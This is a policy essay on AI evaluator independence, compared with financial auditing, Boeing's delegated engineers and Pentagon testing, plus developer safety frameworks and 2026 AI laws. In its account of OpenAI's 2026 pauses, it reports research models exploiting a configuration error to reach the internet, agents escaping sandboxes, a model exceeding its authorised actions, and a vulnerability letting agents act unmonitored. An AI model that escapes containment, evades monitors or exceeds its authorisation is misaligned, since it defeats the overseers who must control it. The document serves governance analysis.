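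Mowshowitz wrote that the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he was pleased that OpenAI was getting the help either way. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Goodfire does not appear to have answered the contract-work criticism directly. According to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Goodfire's announcement described the work as model forensics, a search for known risks and anomalies that ordinary monitoring might miss. The site also repeated a report that OpenAI had approached Goodfire's managers about a takeover, but that they saw more long-term value in staying independent and selling to several developers. That suggests some distance from OpenAI, though a supplier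 would reason the same way.

Mowshowitz's description seems fair, and such contract work may well be more useful to OpenAI than another published report. But it would be a problem if anyone later relied on Goodfire to certify the finished model. Goodfire calls its main product a "model design environment", and its tools can help to shape models as well as inspect them. If OpenAI adjusts its training whenever those tools reveal something bad, the finished model will look fine when inspected with them, either because the problem has gone or because it has taken a form they don't detect. Goodfire couldn't tell which by running the same tools again. That would require a different method, preferably one that had played no part in the training.

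### How auditing handles self-review

Financial auditors faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. An auditor checks a company's accounts so that investors can trust them. By the 1990s, the large audit firms were also earning a lot from consulting for the companies they audited. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans a firm from selling certain services to any public company it audits. These include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets and running the internal audit. An auditor that provided any of these services could end up checking figures or controls that its own colleagues had produced. The Act allows some other services, such as tax advice, if the audit committee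 of the client's board approves them in advance.

By this standard, an organisation that built a developer's monitoring system could not assess that developer's safeguards, but it could assess another developer's, since the ban covers only a firm's own audit clients.

It is less clear whether selling other services actually biased auditors. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) studied newly disclosed fees from about 3,000 US companies. Companies that paid their auditors relatively more for other services tended to make larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that leave managers room for judgement. They were also more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. Both are signs that managers may be manipulating profits and auditors tolerating it. But companies that buy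 a lot of consulting may differ in other ways, and Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found no systematic evidence of bias when they used different controls for company performance.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied a more conspicuous decision, whether to issue a "going concern" opinion. Auditors must issue one when they seriously doubt that a company can survive the coming year, and clients dislike receiving it. In a sample of more than 1,100 financially distressed companies, auditors who earned large fees for other services were no less likely to issue the warning. DeFond and his co-authors suggested that fear of lawsuits and reputational damage had outweighed the wish to keep the income.

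These findings may be compatible. An auditor who withholds a going-concern warning will probably be found out if the company fails, whereas hardly anyone can check a lenient judgement about an accrual. If evaluators behave similarly, bias is more likely to lead them to soften a sentence or skip a test than to claim falsely that a model is safe. Evaluators may also have less to fear than auditors, because investors have often sued audit firms and there is no comparable history of lawsuits over AI evaluations. However, both studies measured fees, which cover both work that the auditor would later check and work that it would not. They are therefore better evidence about financial dependence than about self-review, and the case against self-review still rests mainly on common sense.

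### Keeping the builder away from the verdict

The easiest remedy is to have separate teams in the same organisation, one to build and one to assess. This helps with pride and blind spots, because the assessors did not write the code. But the organisation still has an interest in the result, since both teams answer to the same managers, who have to think about the product's sales. At a company of Irregular's size, the two teams would also be in regular contact. The 2002 Act's ban applies to the audit firm as a whole, so firms cannot avoid it by separating their teams.

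Outsiders can check open-source tools for mistakes, which works well for software like Inspect that many organisations run for their own purposes. It works less well for test environments and monitors. Developers may train on a published test environment, deliberately or by accident, and publishing a monitor could help attackers find what it fails to detect. Open code would not necessarily have prevented the Irregular incidents either, because the mistake lay in how Irregular had configured particular machines, and finding it required inspecting the environment as it ran.

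Auditing also has a precedent for waiting periods. Under the 2002 Act, a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the preceding year. A one-year wait would suit AI tools poorly. Apollo assessed six OpenAI releases in the ten months after its training study, so a year's absence would have deprived the public of a lot of evidence. A year could also be too short, because a developer might use a monitor for three years, and its builder would be no more impartial about it in the third year than in the first. It would make more sense for the builder to stay out of any assessment of the tool for as long as the developer relies on it.

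Builders have the greatest interest in the result when the tool is a monitor or a training method, so the best remedy for these is assessment by a different organisation. OpenAI already plans some of this. METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed, and the two have provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. If Goodfire had helped to debug a model, METR could assess it more credibly than Goodfire could. The assessor would need time to understand the tool, and access to the raw data as well as the builder's summary. The field is also small, so the assessor may share the builder's assumptions or hope to sell something similar itself.

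Evaluators should therefore build tools when they have skills the developer lacks, but they should not judge the tools they build. This restriction can be narrow, so Northfield's evaluator can write the logging software and still assess whether the company's models could help someone make a biological weapon.

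## Who decides on training and release, and should evaluators have a say?

Someone has to decide whether Northfield's agents keep running, regardless of who writes its monitoring software. At the large developers, evaluators supply evidence for such decisions and executives make them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a procedure for this, but each company wrote its own and has rewritten it since the start of 2025.

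### The written procedures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most explicit about who does what. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and sets two danger thresholds in each area. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. A release goes through these steps:

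1. Staff run automated tests on the model. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and determines whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.
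3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm and how well the protections work. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards.
4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

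OpenAI's advisory group has limited power. The chief executive or his designee appoints its members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. He can also decide without the group, and OpenAI has added a line stating that the group cannot "filibuster". When the group wants changes, it has to aim for those that disrupt the company least. Only the board has authority over the chief executive, and the framework does not list any report that the board's committee must see before a release.

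Internal evaluators have the most formal power when they classify a model. The group has the final say on whether a borderline model falls under the framework, and a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards. A committee that only rates models could therefore stop a model's development, much as the evaluator who counts missing commands could stop Northfield's agents. It is unclear whether the chief executive could overrule the rating itself, though the framework gives him "all final decisions".

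OpenAI has since added to this procedure. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It refers to the 2025 document for who decides, although the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has an oversight role for European purposes. OpenAI was rewriting the 2025 document in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to the public, and says the advisory group "may" look at the outcome.

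There is also disagreement about who the testers are. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to work in a similar way. Under version 2, staff wrote a report on what the model could do, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead. Before acting, they had to show their decision and the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

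In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced this with version 3.0, which it calls a voluntary framework. The policy now centres on risk reports that explain why the company went ahead with a model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic could declare in such a report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still proceed. However, if Anthropic goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must both approve.

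In April, version 3.2 of the policy let the Trust request outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic 2026, change log). This gives an outside evaluator a possible route to people above the management, but only if the Trust asks for a review. Another amendment that month made clear that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it, but evaluators cannot invoke this provision.

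Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific about who decides. In the September 2025 version, staff test models against "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, they write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and the company releases the model only after the appropriate governance body finds the argument adequate. Some large-scale uses of a model inside the company go through the same kind of review. The previous version, from February 2025, gave examples of these bodies, including an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council. Neither version names a person who makes the final decision or describes what information the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, receives.

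### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its models several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion, which the company had reached the evening before, to expert assessments and internal evaluations from the preceding few days. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security controls.

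This is better evidence of evaluators' influence than anything in METR's reviews, because a test result changed what OpenAI did within days. It also shows how much the written rules leave to OpenAI's interpretation. They require OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until adequate safeguards have been specified, but OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. OpenAI could defensibly reply that failing to rule out a rating is different from giving it, or that the new controls were the required safeguards.

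On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the good ones, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new safety monitoring also added about 20% to its computing needs.

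In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's account that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

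The public learned of this on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). As far as the public record shows, OpenAI alone tested the repairs and decided they were good enough.

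At the end of September OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

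In its statements about these decisions, OpenAI calls itself "we" and does not name the executive who decided. It also does not say whether the advisory group recommended a pause or the board's committee had to insist on one. Internal evaluators supplied evidence for at least two of the decisions, the partial pause of 7 August and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The experts OpenAI consulted about Astra may have included outsiders, but no outside evaluator has publicly claimed to have helped make any of these decisions.

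Anthropic also slowed down, delaying the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Any role evaluators had in it is also not public.

### From a hearing to a veto

"Having a say" can mean several different things, from being able to speak at a meeting to being able to prevent a release.

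| Power | What the developer can still do | Who has it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be heard | Ignore the advice | Internal evaluators in practice; outside evaluators when the developer invites them |
| Required report before a decision | Read the report and go ahead | OpenAI's internal staff, through the two reports to the advisory group |
| Right to escalate to the board | Go ahead if the board agrees | No evaluator clearly has it; Anthropic's Trust can ask for an outside review |
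| Temporary stop | Go ahead after a delay | No evaluator publicly known |
| Veto | Nothing until the evaluator agrees | No evaluator publicly known |

Outside evaluators have no right to even the weakest of these. OpenAI's advisory group "may opt" to get independent opinions, and OpenAI's 2026 framework also uses "may". METR's recommendations on gpt-oss did reach the group, because OpenAI had arranged it.

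A required report is valuable because it puts the evaluator's findings on record before the developer proceeds. If Northfield cannot restart its helper agents until the evaluator has filed her report, its managers cannot later claim that nobody told them about the missing commands. OpenAI moved in this direction in September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that every frontier reinforcement-learning run should need structured safety documentation before it continues, though the developer writes that documentation about itself.

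Escalation matters when managers have read the report and disagree with it. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic can report suspected breaches of their company's safety policy, and Anthropic widened its reporting channels in 2026. These channels don't help much in the more ordinary case where everyone has followed the policy but the evaluator thinks the decision is wrong.

A temporary stop would let an evaluator halt a training run or a release for a fixed period while someone more senior reviews the evidence. OpenAI already does something similar on a much smaller scale. Its monitors read the reasoning of agents built on Astra and can trigger a security response that interrupts a risky action within moments. No evaluator is known to have the same power over the training run that produced the agent.

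The outside evaluators who entered OpenAI in November did not obviously gain such a power. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover matters such as scope, publication, conflicts of interest and how to resolve disputes. Assessors could conceivably use a dispute procedure to cause a delay, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that any assessor can stop a run or block a release.

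Timing also limits these evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents their work as a complement to its own safety cases, so their findings might reach the people who decide whether training continues. But Apollo's team will be there for four months, whereas OpenAI paused, tested, repaired and resumed training in 11 days. Unless Apollo can report urgent findings immediately, OpenAI could make several such decisions before reading Apollo's conclusions.

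### The argument over a veto

Supporters of a veto can point out that advice tends to fail when it matters most. Most of the recommendations that developers are known to have accepted were cheap to follow, but stopping a frontier model is expensive. OpenAI complained that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other companies applied comparable standards, InfoCom reported. A chief executive in that position has a strong reason to find the evidence for a delay unconvincing. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro. If he is right, it is hard to see why evaluators should leave the final decision to management.

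The pauses of 2026 weaken this argument but don't refute it. OpenAI stopped even though no one could force it to, but every pause came after the Hugging Face attack had made the safety of its models a political issue, when continuing as normal would also have hurt the company. The known cases are also a biased sample, because if an evaluator had asked for a pause in a quieter year and been refused, the public would probably never have heard about it.

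The first argument against giving evaluators a veto is that it blurs responsibility. If Northfield's evaluator lets the helper agents run and one of them wipes a database, she and Northfield can each blame the other, and each might have been less careful because they were relying on the other. She is also badly placed to criticise a decision she helped make.

The tests are also not good enough to be relied on that heavily. Even the critic who complained in 2024 that companies hardly used outside evaluators did not want to force any existing evaluation on them. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 200 planned releases would be dangerous, and that an evaluation catches nine of those 10 but wrongly condemns one in five of the 190 acceptable ones. The evaluator would then block 47 releases, 38 of them by mistake. The blocks would still be worthwhile if each correct one prevented more than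 about 4.2 times as much harm as each mistaken one caused (38 divided by 9). That is easy to believe if a dangerous release could be catastrophic. But developers would see that about four in five blocks were mistakes, and they would press for a weaker test or a more agreeable evaluator.

That pressure may be the most serious problem with a veto. Managers don't need to pressure an adviser they can ignore. But once a billion-dollar release depends on an evaluator's signature, they have every reason to question her methods, remind her of the deadline and ask whether a small change in wording would let her sign. Aviation has experience with this kind of pressure.

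### Boeing's delegated engineers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers select employees to approve some of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, these engineers acted for the regulator while Boeing paid them. The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

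The House Transportation Committee published its final report in September 2020 after an 18-month investigation. The report described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, an outcome the pilot judged catastrophic. At least four of the delegated engineers knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the delegated engineers who answered had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

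The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, likewise found signs of undue pressure on these engineers. It concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. But a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA had followed its own process in certifying the aircraft.

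In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each engineer a manufacturer selects and give the engineers advisers from its own staff. The engineers may talk to the FAA directly, and a supervisor who interferes with their work breaks the law. The FAA must also examine the manufacturer's assumptions about new safety-critical features before it delegates approval of those features. These reforms helped only partly. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking of staff for furloughs.

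For AI developers, the warning applies mostly to giving internal evaluators sign-off authority. Boeing's engineers had formal authority and a regulator behind them, yet many still felt pressure from the people who set their pay. An outside evaluator would not face that pressure but might fear losing access. Approval powers can still work, since the same system had certified many aircraft that flew safely.

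Another objection is that people who share in a decision find it hard to criticise afterwards. The FAA's conduct between the two MAX crashes may illustrate this. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already warned pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, and after China and the European Union had done so. Its officials may have been reluctant to condemn an aircraft they had approved. But they said at the time that they were waiting for data linking the two accidents, so the episode is consistent with the objection but doesn't prove it.

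### The Pentagon's testers

In the US military, a major weapon cannot go from limited to full production until an independent tester has reported on it. The tester is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads a Pentagon office that Congress created in 1983 to oversee realistic trials of new weapons. The director must approve the plan for the trials, and afterwards reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether they were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Other officials decide on production, and they may approve a weapon that the director has criticised.

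The case of the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun for the US Army, shows that such a report can help end a weapons programme. The office assessed the gun's trials unfavourably in 1985. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, cancelled it that August, citing the test results, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion. The office didn't need a veto because its findings were clear and Weinberger was willing to act on them.

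The office's effect on the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, is harder to isolate. In November 2000 the director reported that the Osprey was not operationally suitable, largely because it was unreliable and hard to maintain. Full production did not begin on schedule, but an Osprey crash that December killed four Marines. It was the second fatal crash of the year, and the crashes might have delayed the programme even without the report. The Pentagon approved full production in 2005, after a redesign and new trials.

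The requirement had much less effect on the F-35 fighter. Problems with a simulator delayed the final trials for years, and the director didn't report until early 2024. When the Pentagon approved full production that March, Lockheed Martin had already delivered roughly 1,000 of the jets under what was officially still limited production. An AI developer could similarly get around a required report by calling a release to millions of people a preview.

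Testers do not seem to have slowed weapons programmes much. In *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), the US Government Accountability Office examined complaints about the Pentagon's operational testing office and found few significant disputes and limited increases in cost and delay. Supporters can take this as proof that independent testing adds little cost or delay, though it could equally mean that the office rarely obstructed programmes. The office also depends on the defence secretary's support. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth roughly halved its staff, to 46 people, but left its legal duty to report unchanged.

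### A stop without a signature

The Pentagon's arrangement suits AI evaluators better than Boeing's. The Pentagon's testing director never certifies that a weapon should go into production, so he can criticise it the following year without contradicting himself. His power to reject a test plan also fits what testers know. METR, for example, is much better placed to judge whether OpenAI has tested a model properly than whether releasing it would make the world better off.

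Developers should have to wait for a written report from evaluators before each major step in training or release, and the board should receive that report without management's edits. The F-35 shows that the definition of a major step has to depend on something a developer cannot rename, such as how many people or agents will use the model. In late 2026, OpenAI's chief executive and president proposed requiring companies to prove their safeguards adequate whenever their models pass a set level of capability. They left open how to enforce this, and requiring a report from an outside evaluator would be one place to start.

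A report alone may arrive too late when a training run is already going wrong, so there is a reasonable case for also letting the evaluator order a temporary stop. At Northfield, she could halt the helper agents for ten working days, and the board could lift the halt sooner if it gave its reasons in writing. After that, the agents would restart unless the managers or the board decided otherwise, so her approval would never be required. A short stop also does better on the invented numbers, because Northfield would lose ten days to a mistaken stop instead of losing an entire product. But a correct stop prevents harm only if somebody uses the ten days to fix the problem.

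Such a power would still distort judgments and incentives a little. If she did not use it, some people would assume she approved, and a developer that resented a stop could decline to invite her back. Nobody has publicly tried it at an AI company, so it would be sensible to start with one kind of decision, such as whether to restart training after an escape. OpenAI faced that decision in September 2026, and ten more days would have given METR and Redwood time to check at least some of the repairs.

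## Does any law give an evaluator's findings force?

A developer that voluntarily adopts a waiting period or a temporary stop can also drop it. A law could prevent this, but none of the main American or European laws on frontier AI gives an outside evaluator power over training or release. They also don't require a developer to act simply because an outside evaluator has found something wrong. The European Union comes closest, because its regulator can evaluate a model itself and then order changes.

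The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a 2025 code of practice sets out how they can comply. In the United States, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026, and California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, that September. California and New York already had laws on frontier AI, but neither of those laws requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

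The only federal legislation is a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to two House committees that day, and it had gone no further by September. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, is not a law. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

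| Instrument | Is an outside evaluator required? | What does it examine? | Who chooses it? | Who receives or oversees its work? | Must anyone act on an adverse finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Promised, but not legally required | Whether controls and monitoring work as intended | The company | A committee of the company's board | The companies promise to fix problems, but the Accord has no means of enforcement |
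| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | The model's dangerous capabilities and tendencies | The developer | The EU's AI Office, through the developer's report | No, but the developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable |
| EU AI Act, regulator's own evaluation | No, but the regulator may appoint experts | Compliance with the Act, or the model's risks | The European Commission | The Commission | No, but the Commission can order fixes or withdraw the model |
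| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the act and with the developer's own framework | The developer | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy | No, but the attorney general can seek penalties for violations |
| California SB 813 | No | The risks of a system or model | The client | The client; the state gets a yearly report on the verifier's methods | No |
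| California AB 1405 | No | Controls needed to comply with state law | The client | The audited company | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, for very large developers | Whether the developer reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level | The developer, from licensed verifiers | A federal under secretary oversees the verifier | The government's powers are limited until a catastrophe is imminent |

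### Compliance and adequacy

These instruments differ most in what the outsider examines. An outsider auditing compliance checks whether a company did what a law or its own policy requires, while one assessing adequacy judges whether the policy would keep the risk acceptably low even if the company followed it perfectly.

Suppose Northfield's policy is to test its monitoring log every month. A compliance auditor finds records of 12 tests in 12 months and reports that Northfield has complied. But the tests may all have used ordinary agents, in which case nobody has noticed that helper agents' commands are missing from the log. Someone judging adequacy would ask which kinds of activity the tests leave out, and would have a decent chance of finding the gap.

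Illinois requires the first kind of check in SB 315, which applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards and secures its models. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also describes this as an audit of compliance with the framework requirements. The act doesn't specify how low the thresholds or how strong the safeguards must be. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, but a developer could apparently satisfy this by writing that it uses them when it sees fit.

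This gives developers an incentive to make vague promises. If Northfield promises to log every agent command, a single test that finds 12 commands missing shows that it broke the promise, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. An auditor will struggle to show that Northfield broke a promise only to "monitor agents appropriately". A developer can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The auditor will then hold it to the new version.

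Compliance audits are still useful. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could probably have told the public whether the partial pause on Astra satisfied the company's own rule about Critical models.

An ambitious auditor could also judge adequacy to some extent. SB 315 requires a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift towards making companies demonstrate that their risk processes operate as intended. The White House Accord uses almost the same phrase. An auditor who takes that phrase seriously might issue harmless commands through Northfield's agents instead of just reading its test records. But Northfield still decides what it intends the log to capture, so it could reply that it never meant the log to cover helpers.

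The FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to retain a verifier for "ongoing assessment" of whether its framework and safeguards protect acceptably against catastrophe, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the cut-off for "very large" at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest existing equivalent, since they assessed more than whether Anthropic had followed its procedures.

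Nobody has agreed what level of risk is acceptable or how to measure it, so two competent verifiers could disagree about the same safeguards, and the developer could hire the more lenient one. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that Andrew Freedman heads, argues that competition would improve verifiers' methods and that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field". This seems too optimistic for rare disasters. The clients of a lenient verifier and a strict one might all go ten years without a catastrophe, in which case the government would learn little about which verifier to trust. Smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face attack would provide some earlier evidence, but only about some risks.

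### When the EU code allows a developer to do without

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but it does not require an outsider to take part. The code of practice adds that requirement for developers who choose to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

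Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model for each serious risk, in addition to their own tests. Under one of the code's two exceptions, a developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that meets the code's conditions for comparison. This makes sense for minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself, partly from benchmark scores, which may not reveal a new danger.

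The other exception applies when a developer searches early and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days is the code's example of a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the omission in its report to the AI Office.

With only a few dozen organisations in the field, an honest search for evaluators could easily fail. A search could also fail because the developer offered four days of testing and a restrictive contract. The code requires developers to give evaluators adequate time and access, so the AI Office could reject that excuse, but only if it asks what the developer offered. It would help if every developer that used this exception had to publish the terms evaluators turned down.

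### After an adverse finding

In Illinois, an auditor who finds a violation must explain it and may recommend improvements, but the developer does not have to adopt them. Only the attorney general can sue, and the fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The audit is annual, so its findings could arrive many months after a release. Publicity may matter more than the fine, because the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

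The AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers over these models, which it can use from August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, 300 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

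An outside evaluator hired under the code cannot start any of this herself, but her report reaches the AI Office as part of the developer's own report. Alarming findings would give the Commission an obvious reason to investigate. The Pentagon's arrangement is similar, except that the Pentagon's tester does not depend on the manufacturer for the job.

The FRONTIER Act would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of its reporting rules. Fathom supports the bill but thinks it gives the government too few ways to make a company close a gap early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This is a serious weakness, because judging adequacy is useful mainly for revealing a problem before anyone gets hurt, and the developer could spend that time disputing the finding. OpenAI endorsed the bill's outside reviews in September without backing the whole bill, according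 to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The Accord promises the most, although it is voluntary. Under the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company commits to an independent board committee that will receive the outside evaluator's reports and "ensure any issues identified are remediated". Neither Illinois nor California requires this. But the Accord sets no deadline for remediation and does not specify who decides what counts as an issue. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president described the approach as "self-policing". In practice, the Accord may make it harder for a board committee that has read a warning to claim ignorance later.

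### Auditors, evaluators and verifiers

The names for the outsider vary and are only a rough guide to the job. The EU code refers to "evaluators", who test models. Illinois requires an "independent audit" by a "third party", and separately uses "third-party evaluators" for those who help assess a model's risks. The Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could presumably satisfy it with either METR or an accounting firm. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not prescribe a testing method either.

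Under California's SB 813, an "independent verification organization" is an AI auditor that the state has recognised as expert in assessing risk. No developer has to hire one, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), although the role sounds close to a judge of adequacy. Another California bill, AB 1405, regulates audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, anyone who performs such an audit must register with the state. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that companies keep their safety commitments, and California law already requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. An evaluator who checks this might be conducting a regulated audit, even if she doesn't call herself an auditor.

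AB 1405 also has the clearest rule against self-review. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not evaluate anything that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated for the auditee". If Northfield's evaluator had written the logging software, she could not audit it. A monitor sold to many companies is a harder case because its maker could argue that it was not designed "for" any one of them. The law lets auditors sell other services but bars them from an audit if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

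The other instruments are looser. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other but allows ordinary fees. It doesn't explicitly stop a firm from auditing its own work, though its requirement that audits follow generally accepted auditing standards may do so indirectly. SB 813 requires the state to consider whether a verifier depends on the developer operationally or lets the developer control its conclusions. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show independence from the AI industry. Read strictly, that might exclude Apollo, which sells monitoring software. The EU code also calls for independence, but the qualifications it lists concern expertise, security and confidentiality, not sales. The Accord has no rule on the matter.

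An auditor who breaks AB 1405 can lose its registration. A developer that ignores an honest auditor faces no penalty under that law.

### Findings in court

A finding may matter more in a lawsuit than in any of these procedures. The first version of SB 813, in 2025, would have protected developers from civil liability for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). That would have put certifiers under much the same pressure as an evaluator with a veto. Under the final law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant to a case about harm but does not settle it.

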